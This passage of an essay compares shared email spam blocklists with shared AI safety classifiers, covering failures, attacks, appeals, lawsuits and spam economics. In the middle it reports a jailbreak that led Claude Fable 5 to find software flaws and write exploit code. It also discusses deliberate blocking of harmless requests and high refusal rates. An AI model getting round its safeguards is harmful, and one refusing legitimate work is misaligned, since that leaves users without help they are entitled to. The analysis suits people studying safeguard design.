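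Siles could not tell why ORDB had done this. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008), a post on a site that tracks blocklists, gives the same motive as Jared, which was to get rid of unwanted queries. As the title suggests, people whose mail bounced thought that ORDB had listed them specifically. To fix the problem, each administrator only had to delete a line from a settings file, but first they had to find out about it, and email could no longer reach them.

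### A list that closed quietly

SORBS closed more carefully, and it failed open. Its owner, the security company Proofpoint, shut it down on 5 June 2024 (*Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net*, 2024). SORBS's founder, Michelle Sullivan, announced in *SORBS is gone* (2024) that Proofpoint would empty the list and then park its domain on servers set aside for the purpose.

People can easily fail to notice that a blocklist is empty. When SORBS closed, HetrixTools (2024), a company that tells customers when their addresses are on a blocklist, at first reported as good news that some customers' addresses had apparently been removed from it. The company took about two days to learn that SORBS had shut down.

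Some mail operators may have been better off without the SORBS blocklist. It blocked far more legitimate mail than Spamhaus or SpamCop in a comparison by Sinha and colleagues, though they made that comparison 16 years before SORBS closed.

The domain remained a risk because whoever controls a dead list's domain can decide what its remaining users reject. heise's *Blocked out* reports that spammers were trying to acquire it. Something similar had already happened to blackholes.us. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it had been closed for two years when a new holder of its internet addresses began to answer every query with a listing.

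Even an active list can fail closed for some users. In 2026 Spamhaus warned people using its free lists from Oracle's network that some or all of their mail might be blocked after 15 April unless they changed their settings. This was probably because Spamhaus would start sending them error codes, which some servers mistake for listings.

### The attack on Spamhaus

In March 2013 attackers tried to force Spamhaus offline. On 16 March they took down its website and some of its email, and the site was back two days later, according to Cisco's *Chronology of a DDoS* (2013). Spamhaus had turned to Cloudflare, a company that spreads incoming traffic across data centres around the world. *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* (Prince, 2013) describes how the attack on the website grew from 10 to 120 gigabits per second, over a hundred times what Osirusoft had faced. The attackers then targeted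 the networks that carry Cloudflare's traffic, one of which received more than 300 gigabits per second. People at Spamhaus told Cisco that the blocklist data had not come under significant attack.

Attackers also made Spamhaus's list fail closed. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and one network falsely announced that it could reach the address of a Spamhaus name server. Networks that accepted the announcement sent their lookups to a fake server, which reported every sender as listed.

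Greenhost's *Spam? Not Spam?* (2013) describes the effect on one hosting company. The impostor had replaced one of Spamhaus's 22 public name servers, so about 5% of Greenhost's incoming mail got a false listing. A company that rejected mail on any listing would have lost those messages. Greenhost's filter combined about 30 rules and only added points for a listing, so it marked too much mail as spam but did not lose all of the affected messages.

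Greenhost noticed the problem because it recorded how many points each rule contributed, and the Spamhaus rule was suddenly contributing far more than usual. Its routers should have ignored the false announcement. Greenhost corrected their settings and restored normal service the same day.

### A date rule in everyone's software

SpamAssassin failed on New Year's Day 2010 without being attacked. One of its rules added points to the spam score of messages dated far in the future, and the rule's pattern covered every year from 2010 to 2099. When 2010 arrived, the rule matched most new mail and added up to 3.6 points, according to *NOTICE*, which O'Shea (2010) wrote to users on behalf of the project.

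This was like lowering everyone's threshold from the usual 5 to as little as 1.4. Legitimate messages that already looked slightly suspicious now counted as spam, though SpamAssassin did not block everything. Sebenste (2010), who ran a university mail server, posted an example that scored 5.2. The date rule contributed 3.4 points, and the other 1.8 came from a subject line in capitals.

Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* reports that someone had noticed the mistake in November 2008 and that the developers had corrected it in the source code in June 2009 but had not sent the correction to users. Sebenste ran the update program that morning, but it made no difference. The developers released the fix at about 19:00 UTC.

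Each server then had to fetch the fix, and companies that had built SpamAssassin's rules into their own products had to pass it on. *SpamAssassin Problems* (2010), a post on a blog about email delivery, predicted that a lot of legitimate mail would be blocked over the next few weeks. An administrator who replied to Sebenste had no false positives, because a filter trained on that server's own mail had cancelled out the extra points. Like Greenhost, this administrator relied on a shared component that had gone wrong, but had other evidence to offset the error.

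### One filter or six

The case for separate filters is more mixed than these failures may suggest, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose six AI providers each run a classifier that has a 5% chance of missing a given attack, and an attacker tries all six.

- With independent classifiers, the chance that at least one misses the attack is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.
- With one shared classifier, the chance is 5%.

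An attacker who is free to choose any provider is therefore five times as likely to succeed somewhere if the classifiers are separate. But when the shared classifier misses an attack, it misses it at every provider:

| Providers that miss the attack | Six independent classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 95% |
| One | 23.2% | 0% |
| Two | 3.1% | 0% |
| Three to five | 0.2% | 0% |
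| All six | 1 in 64 million | 5% |
| Average number | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average number of open providers is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 whether or not they share a classifier. With a shared classifier, misses are rarer but affect more providers at once, so the variance of that number rises sixfold, from 0.285 to 1.71.

Whether a shared classifier or separate ones are safer depends on how the harm grows with the number of providers an attack gets through. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer, so the shared classifier is much safer. If the harm is proportional to that number, as it might be with fraud, the expected harm is the same either way. If a failure everywhere at once does extra damage, separate classifiers are safer. This comparison leaves out attackers' effort, which also depends on how many providers a classifier protects.

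An attacker can also try several versions of an attack. If six versions each have an independent 5% chance of getting past the shared classifier, the attacker's overall chance is again 26%, and any version that succeeds will work at all six providers. Against six independent classifiers, the same versions would give the attacker 36 chances, with an 84% probability of at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁶). Sharing still helps against an attacker who needs only one success, but it reduces the risk by a smaller factor than it does when the attacker has a single version (from 26% to 5%).

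When one provider instead puts several classifiers in a row and blocks anything that any of them flags, an attack has to get past all of them. If each classifier misses 5% of attacks, two independent ones would both miss 0.25% (0.05²), and six would all miss 1 in 64 million. Six copies of the same classifier would still miss 5%. Wrongful blocks also add up, as they do with combined blocklists. If each classifier flags 0.4% of harmless requests, six independent ones would block about 2.4%, while six copies would block 0.4%.

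### Do separate AI classifiers fail separately?

People in computer security have long argued about monoculture, the use of one system by nearly everyone. In *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger, because a single flaw could affect most of the world's computers at once. They wanted governments to encourage more variety.

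*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) describes a subtler problem. It models two companies that hire from the same group of applicants and can either judge for themselves or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either company alone. Both may choose the algorithm, yet their hires can be worse overall than if both had judged for themselves, because the second company no longer judges independently the applicants the first one passed over. AI providers don't compete for requests in this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But they could face a similar temptation, since each would probably pick the most accurate classifier available and have little reason to pick a worse one for the sake of variety.

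The 26% figure is right only if the six classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if the classifiers are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so models' mistakes may be becoming more alike as the models improve.

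*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the real models was right, but voting could not identify which one.

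Neither paper tested safety classifiers. A classifier that answers yes or no can be wrong about a harmful request in only one way, so wrong answers always match, and the important question is whether classifiers miss the same requests. The failure of the 15-model vote is more relevant here than the 87%, because a majority vote can only be wrong if many models fail on the same question.

Suppose that on half of all attacks the six classifiers always fail or succeed together, and on the other half they are independent. The chance that at least one misses an attack is then about 16%, and the chance that all six do is 2.5%. The average number that miss an attack is still 0.3. Providers would already face half the risk of a common failure without the benefits of a common repair. Training their classifiers on shared jailbreaks could make them more alike, although it should also reduce the number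 of attacks they miss.

FAR.AI's comparison is some evidence against this, since only two of the four models withstood its attacks. But filters of unequal strength are not necessarily independent, and an attack that beats the two strongest might well beat the others too.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards put its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

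After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by Anthropic, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, although the safeguard had failed against one narrow technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

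Anthropic disagreed with the decision from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's description of the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, since the other models were publicly available. The dispute led Anthropic to propose its severity scale for jailbreaks.

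To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this figure. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

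If five other companies had been using the same classifier, Amazon's technique would probably have got past it at all six, though what an attacker gained would have depended on each company's model. A government might have restricted all six companies' models if it was concerned about the classifier, or only those that could do more than widely available models if it was concerned about capability. The report that prompted the actual order was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5.

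While Fable 5 was unavailable, its users could turn to other companies' models. Suppose each of six providers has a 5% chance per year of a 19-day suspension because of its classifier. The expected loss across all six is 6 × 0.05 × 19, or 5.7 days of service a year, whether or not they share a classifier. But if they shared one and a government restricted every provider that used it, customers would lose access to all six at once about every 20 years, which would almost never happen with independent classifiers.

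A shared classifier would also have needed only one repair. Anthropic retrained its classifier and satisfied the government in 18 days, but six companies with separate classifiers might each have had to do the same if the technique worked on all six. But if all six companies had adopted the new classifier, their customers would also have had more harmless coding requests refused, even on models that could find only the flaws any other model could find.

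## Who is wrongly blocked, and who can put it right?

Shared filters block mail from some people who have never sent spam. These people may share an IP address with a spammer, or belong to a network that a blocklist's operator wants to pressure. Some have paid fees to get unblocked, and others have gone to court. AI providers now block some harmless requests on purpose, and a user who objects has to rely on a procedure the provider designed.

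### Blocked because of a neighbour

Many small organisations send mail from an IP address they share with their hosting company's other customers. If one customer sends spam and a blocklist adds the address, the other customers' mail may be blocked too. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns of this and advises senders to limit sharing, but a separate address costs more.

When a hosting company would not remove a spammer, SPEWS, which Osirusoft hosted, deliberately harmed the company's other customers by listing them too. The aim was for them to complain or leave, so that the company would lose more than it earned from the spammer. The people who ran SPEWS stayed anonymous and gave no contact address, which protected them from lawsuits and revenge. A listed business could therefore appeal only in public newsgroups, where the usual advice was to put pressure on its hosting company or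 switch to another.

Uceprotect publishes separate lists of single addresses, blocks of addresses and whole networks, so a mail operator can use the first without the others. The harm from its wider lists is limited because few operators use Uceprotect. Only 3,304 domains named it in the bounce messages that Li and colleagues studied, about 1% of the number that named Spamhaus. If Spamhaus listed whole networks in the same way, it would cut off their innocent customers from much of the world's email.

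Pressure of this kind can work. Microsoft closed its open relays within days of MAPS listing them. But the customers who lose their mail did not choose to host the spammer, and they may be unable to switch providers quickly.

People who run their own small mail servers often have nobody to ask when a large provider blocks them. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer, gave up running his in 2022 and explained why in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years I have thrown in the towel*. He had set up the recommended forms of authentication, but large providers still rejected his messages or hid them. This is one man's account, and the providers' problem is hard because a careful hobbyist's server and a spammer's new one both have little history.

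### Getting off a list

Most lists let senders ask for early removal, but Li and colleagues found six where this was difficult:

| List | Rule for early removal |
|---|---|
| Gbudb | Offers no removal on request |
| Justspam | The sender must not be on any of 14 other popular lists |
| Uceprotect, Spfbl, Backscatterer | The sender must pay; the highest fee was $500 |
| S5h | The request must come from the listed address itself |

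Some of these rules have a sensible purpose. S5h wants to stop spammers who abuse someone else's open relay from removing the listing. But a business that uses a hosting company's mail server cannot send a removal request from that server's address, so it has to persuade the hosting company to send one.

Removal fees may discourage spammers from applying, and they help pay for the list. They also let the operator earn money from listing someone by mistake. Uceprotect listed the researchers' test servers, which had never sent spam, and automatically removed them after seven days. A business in that position could pay or go a week without reliable email.

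### What the courts decided

Several companies sued MAPS in 2000. One of them, the polling company Harris Interactive, also sued internet providers that used the list, and asked for a temporary restraining order to make MAPS take Harris off the list. A judge refused on 8 August. A MAPS spokesperson thought the judge had found Harris's claim of irreparable harm weak (Schonwald, 2000, *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*). According to InternetNews' *24/7, MAPS Clash over Exactis Lawsuit*, Harris dropped its suits in September after Microsoft's Hotmail agreed to accept its mail, so Harris got relief from a company that used the list rather than from MAPS.

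Yesmail, an email marketing company, settled on MAPS's terms and promised to write only to people who had confirmed their subscriptions. Exactis, which sent bulk mail for other companies, argued that those companies were responsible for getting recipients' permission. When MAPS listed about 150 of its servers in November 2000, Exactis sued and won a temporary restraining order that forced MAPS to remove them. The two sides settled in October 2001, and unlike Yesmail, Exactis's new owner did not have to require confirmed subscriptions. A former MAPS employee, writing on Spam Resource, considered this a loss for MAPS. MAPS had hoped that lawsuits would produce rulings in favour of blocklists, but none of these three led to a final ruling on whether it had the right to list the companies.

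The marketing company e360 Insight brought the best-known suit against Spamhaus in Illinois in 2006, after Spamhaus listed it as a spammer. Spamhaus, based in London, withdrew its defence because it did not accept the court's authority, so the court ruled for e360 by default, awarded it $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to remove the listing. In 2007 an appeals court threw out the award and the order but let the default stand. A trial on damages alone then awarded e360 $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011 because e360 had not properly proved its losses. Spamhaus won in practice, but no court decided whether e360 was a spammer.

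US law also protects filtering directly. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, has two parts:

- Part A protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service" who in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
- Part B protects those who give others the technical means to restrict access to such material. It does not mention good faith.

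In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the maker of a program that displayed advertisements sued the security company Kaspersky for blocking the program. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Part B protected Kaspersky. The court treated Kaspersky's software as an interactive computer service because it connected customers to the company's update servers. One judge warned that a company might use this protection to block a competitor.

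In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes had started to label Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. The court let Enigma's suit continue without deciding whether that was Malwarebytes' motive.

A company that supplies a safety classifier to AI providers could plausibly claim the same protection as Kaspersky. The classifier is a technical means of blocking, and instructions for making malware or a weapon are probably "otherwise objectionable". A classifier that runs on its supplier's servers fits the *Zango* ruling well, but the protection is harder to claim for one that a provider downloads and that never contacts its developer again.

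The provider that uses the classifier has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230(c)(2), which covers restricting access to material. When a provider refuses a request, the answer never exists, so a court might see the refusal as declining to do work rather than restricting access. The refused user would still need grounds to sue, such as breach of contract, and could struggle to find them if the provider's terms allow it to refuse.

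The *Enigma* ruling matters particularly for shared classifiers because the companies that might share one compete with one another and with companies they might block. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards covered the development of frontier language models. If several leading developers shared such a rule, a smaller rival could argue that they were using safety as an excuse to hold it back.

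### The dispute over political mail

The longest argument about bias in a spam filter is over American political campaigns and Gmail. It began with a study by computer scientists at North Carolina State University. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, opened 102 accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed up for mail from two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates and collected more than 318,000 messages between July and November 2020. All three services treated the parties differently:

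| Service | Whose mail it marked as spam more often | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Right-wing candidates | 59.3 |
| Outlook | Left-wing candidates | 20.4 |
| Yahoo | Left-wing candidates | 14.2 |

The researchers then used some accounts the way real people might. Reading the messages barely changed the difference in Gmail, but moving them into or out of the spam folder reduced it sharply, because Gmail learned from the corrections. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, later said that the bias almost disappeared in Gmail but not in Outlook or Yahoo. The large difference in Gmail therefore applies to new users who have not corrected the filter. The researchers saw no reason to think that any of the services had deliberately biased their filters.

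Republicans focused their complaints on Gmail. The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, accusing it of suppressing the committee's email because of the party's views. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023, partly because of Section 230, and dismissed an amended version in 2024. The Federal Election Commission also rejected a complaint that Google had in effect made an illegal contribution to the Democrats.

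The dispute returned in August 2025, when the FTC's chair wrote to Google's parent company after the New York Post reported that Gmail was marking mail with links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. The letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), warned that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" to all senders whatever their ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

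Spam specialists had a different explanation. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that WinRed's mail hit the spamtraps of an Estonian company, Koli-Lõks, far more often than mail from ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. The blocklist SURBL had similar data. Its head, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, insisted that SURBL did not care about the content and that the mail "should not end up in spamtraps". He thought the senders had probably bought lists of addresses. (Krebs on Security calls the 2022 study "debunked" and attributes it to political consultants, but its authors worked at a university.)

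The study and the trap data are consistent. The researchers had asked for the mail they received, so most of what Gmail hid from them was not spam under Spamhaus's definition, whereas the owners of the spamtraps had not asked for any mail. A campaign can write to both kinds of address, and a filter that judges it by its mail to spamtraps will also hide its mail from willing supporters. A neutral rule about spamtraps can therefore affect one party much more than the other if that party's senders are less careful about which addresses they mail.

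Google stopped using SURBL's data in September 2025. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a later study of the effect by two economists. From February to April 2025, first-time donations through WinRed fell by 83% among Outlook users alone. From 30 June to 15 September, they were 75% below normal among users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The economists estimated that WinRed lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, over the two periods.

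That is about $823 for each missing donation, so the total probably includes money that these donors would have given later. The total also doesn't show how much of the filtering was wrong, only how much money the party lost to it, because people who never signed up for the emails might have donated too.

In August 2026 Google announced that campaigns could become "verified senders", whose mail would go to Gmail inboxes from 8 September. To qualify, a campaign must register with an election authority, pass an identity check, and have no more than 0.3% of its messages marked as spam by users over 14 days. Google said this would help people get mail they want and keep them "fully in control of their inboxes" (Campaigns & Elections, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, 2026). A Republican fundraiser welcomed the change as overdue, while the head of a progressive advertising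 company objected to "special treatment" for political mail.

Campaigns got this exception after years of lawsuits and pressure from politicians. Fenollosa could only close his server.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

An AI provider can decide in advance to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". Its classifiers for Fable 5 block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. With this margin, a jailbreak that misleads the classifier only slightly will usually unlock something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

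For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power grid | The classifiers should block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a client's system with permission, to test it; writing exploits | Anthropic expects to block them until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can find | The classifiers let many through but still block a large share |
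| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs | The classifiers should allow them but sometimes block them |

Security workers are therefore the most affected, since they may need help with everything in the second and third rows. Anthropic concedes that many high-risk requests are part of their daily work, and that a request's legitimacy depends on who is asking and with what authorisation. A classifier usually cannot determine this from the request, just as a spam filter cannot determine from a newsletter whether the reader signed up for it.

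Safeguards can block a large share of harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a well-known test of graduate-level science, but 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. If the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, its safeguards blocked about 40% of the test. These results are from June 2026, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier.

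Users can only object to a block if they know about it. Fable 5's blocks are usually visible to users, but its safeguards on language-model development were hidden at first. Anthropic made them visible after complaints and told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards, like spam filters that silently discard email, leave people unable to tell that anything has gone wrong.

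### Appeals and proof of identity

Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review. The review matters because a member whose own account is in good standing can lose access when Anthropic suspends the organisation, much as a blocklist can block mail from a spammer's neighbours.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, and about 11% of those succeeded.

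The number of wrongful bans is hard to work out from these figures. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably much lower, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But it could easily be more than 42,000, since some wrongly banned people give up and reviewers can make mistakes. The bans also include accounts opened from countries Anthropic does not serve, so many of them have nothing to do with classifiers.

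A security worker whose requests Claude keeps blocking can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which apply to several Claude models but not to Fable:

- **Defense Access** is for work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them. They need evidence such as an accreditation, and reviews should take two weeks but have been taking longer.
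- **Specialized Access** is for tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets. Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government and sets no deadline.

A small testing firm that has no accreditation and hasn't published a flaw it discovered can still get Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

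An applicant may also fail for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. According to an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation works and is more cautious if the organisation's main customers are armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, called Daybreak. If Daybreak's identity check fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks. A technical error once led OpenAI to remove access from some approved users. It apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get their access back.

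Some users describe worse experiences. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a cybersecurity recruiter wrote that the company had banned them after they pasted in candidates' résumés that mentioned "exploit development". The recruiter said OpenAI rejected their appeal and refused to consider another. Nobody has verified this account, but the mistake is plausible because cybersecurity résumés contain many of the same terms as requests for help with an attack.

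### If every provider gave the same answer

A wrongly refused user can currently try another company. In another forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports that Anthropic approved them immediately while OpenAI's check kept failing. If the companies had shared one decision, this person would have had access to both or neither.

Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. Suppose six providers have the same million legitimate users, and each wrongly bans 1,000 of them, independently of the others. About 6,000 people lose access to one provider, and almost nobody loses access to more than one. If every provider also enforces the other five's bans, the same 6,000 people lose access to all six.

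Each mistake would also be harder to correct. The provider that made it has the evidence, so the others could not easily review the ban. They would have to wait for the first provider to correct the mistake and then do the same. If Anthropic's bans had applied at six providers, its 42,000 reversals would have required about 250,000 corrections.

Supporters of a common standard can answer that attackers want somewhere else to go when one company blocks them, and that a strict company may lose customers to a lenient one. Anthropic wants laws for frontier models that apply equally to every developer. It benefits from this argument because its rivals would have to accept some of the same burdens, but the argument is still sound for models with similar abilities.

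A common standard could also help legitimate users. A small testing firm could prove its identity once instead of applying to each company. Published categories would make refusals more predictable, and a successful appeal could restore access everywhere. The companies' different standards don't always give people a real choice now. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were meeting high refusal rates at several leading companies.

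But competition gives providers a reason to correct their mistakes, because users may leave a provider that refuses a harmless question if they can get it answered elsewhere. Comparing models also shows which refusals achieve nothing. Anthropic called Amazon's jailbreak minor based on such a comparison, which it could not have made if every model had refused.

The argument for a common standard is strongest for prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, because refusing them harms few legitimate users and one lenient provider can make the other providers' refusals ineffective. The argument is much weaker for the safety margin. Anthropic believes that most requests in the margin are harmless, but blocks them because its classifier cannot reliably separate them from dangerous ones. Another company with a better classifier, or a less capable model, has no reason to refuse them.

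## What besides filtering reduced spam, and where does the comparison with AI break down?

Filters keep most spam out of inboxes, but people still send a great deal of it. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that spam made up 44.99% of email worldwide that year. The company's figure for 2017 was 56%, according to Bisson (2018). The number of spam messages per non-spam message therefore fell by just over a third, from about 1.27 to 0.82. These shares depend on where a company counts, because blocklists can reject much of the spam before it reaches a content filter. They also fall when people send more legitimate mail.

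According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, a post from October 2023, Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, more than 99.9% of the total. At most about 15 million a day therefore get through, or one for every hundred users if Gmail still had the 1.5 billion it reported in 2019. (Nearly 15 billion is far below the 100 billion a day that Google's 2019 figures implied, so Google probably overstated then how much of the last 0.1% its new models caught.)

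Phishing shows no sign of decline. APWG, an industry group that tracks it, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Some mail systems stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group, so its count may be too low.

### Why spam needs volume

Spam pays only in enormous quantities. Infected computers in the Storm botnet received their instructions through other infected computers. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how the researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and redirected the links in spam that Storm was about to send anyway to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy.

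Over 26 days, almost 350 million spam messages brought 28 people to the purchase page, or one for every 12.5 million. If all 28 had bought what they chose, they would have spent a total of $2,731.88. Sending that many messages through a rented botnet would have cost more than $25,000.

Sales therefore came to about $7.80 per million messages. A spammer who worked for such a pharmacy kept roughly half, or $3.90, but renting a botnet to send a million messages cost just under $80. Storm kept advertising the pharmacy anyway, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were sending the spam for themselves and paid only to run the botnet.

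Their profit on each million messages can be written as

profit = *mg* − *c*

where *m* is the share that gets past filters, *g* is what the spammer would earn if every message got through, and *c* is the cost of sending. Here *mg* is $3.90. Suppose *c* is $2.50, which is an invented figure. The spammer makes $1.40 per million. If filters improve so that half as much spam gets through, *mg* falls to $1.95 and the spammer loses 55 cents per million. A filter can ruin this business while still missing some spam.

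Kanich and colleagues also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective filtering, so better filters at the large providers would not halve a spammer's income. They warn that their campaign is a single data point, but they think margins may be thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers.

Sending in volume also makes spammers easier to detect. Of the 40,864 infected machines that sent delivery reports, 81% appeared on a blocklist. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. Someone who asks an AI model one dangerous question leaves much less evidence.

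### The disconnection of McColo

In November 2008, spam fell by more than half almost overnight because McColo, a hosting company in California, was disconnected from the internet. McColo housed the control servers of six major botnets. The Washington Post showed its evidence about McColo to the two companies that provided its internet connections, and both cut it off on 11 November. The infected computers were still running, but the botnets' operators could no longer send them instructions.

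Spamhaus' *another one bytes the dust* reports that spam fell by about 60% after McColo lost its internet connection, while other organisations' estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. When McColo briefly got another connection, its botnets started sending spam again within hours.

The relief lasted about four months. Google (2009) measured a 70% drop in spam, followed by 156% growth by January. If that growth started from the low point, spam was already back to about three quarters of its former level. It had fully recovered by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). That report suggests that spammers may have built sturdier botnets that sent less spam, to avoid exposing another host.

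Later shutdowns achieved even less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month of one host's closure (3FN) and within two days of another's (Real Host). Security companies then targeted the botnets, but spammers rented or built others. Spam was 6% higher in early 2010 than a year earlier, although spammers had still been recovering from the McColo shutdown for most of that earlier quarter.

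The McColo shutdown also changed which filters were useful. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider's check for nonexistent recipient addresses stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days. Afterwards, it stopped about 50,000. Blocklists also caught fewer messages, and the drop was proportionally larger than the fall in spam as a whole.

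The disconnected botnets had evidently sent much of the spam that was easiest to recognise. If an AI provider banned its crudest abusers, its shared lists could likewise catch a smaller share of the remaining abuse, even though the lists had not become any worse.

### The banks behind the spam

Spammers could replace a host quickly, but the shops they advertised had more trouble replacing a bank. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They visited the sites, made more than 100 purchases and traced which banks took the money. They then compared what a seller needs to stay in business:

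| What the seller needs | How concentrated the supply was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | $5–200 per thousand infected computers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, plus fees and money held in reserve |

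The first row has not changed much. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* reports that criminals' bulk domain registrations rose 177% in a year.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed a payment blocklist, under which banks that issue cards to Americans would refuse certain online payments to listed banks. Investigators could update the list by making a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account.

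Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product, trace the seller's bank and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effects over two years on 40 sales programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission.

The trade in counterfeit software suffered most, because one software company pursued every new account that the sellers opened. At least two of the sellers' programmes survived by dropping that company's products, although a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade and, a week later, that all the programmes had closed.

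Pharmacies mostly found other banks. Of the 32 pharmacy accounts that drew complaints, 4 (13%) went out of use and left the researchers unable to buy anything more, compared with 6 of the 16 software accounts (38%). Among accounts that drew no complaints, the share was 18% for both trades, so complaints did not visibly increase closures among pharmacies. Complaints did make business more expensive, because a seller who lost a bank could also lose over $1 million held in reserve.

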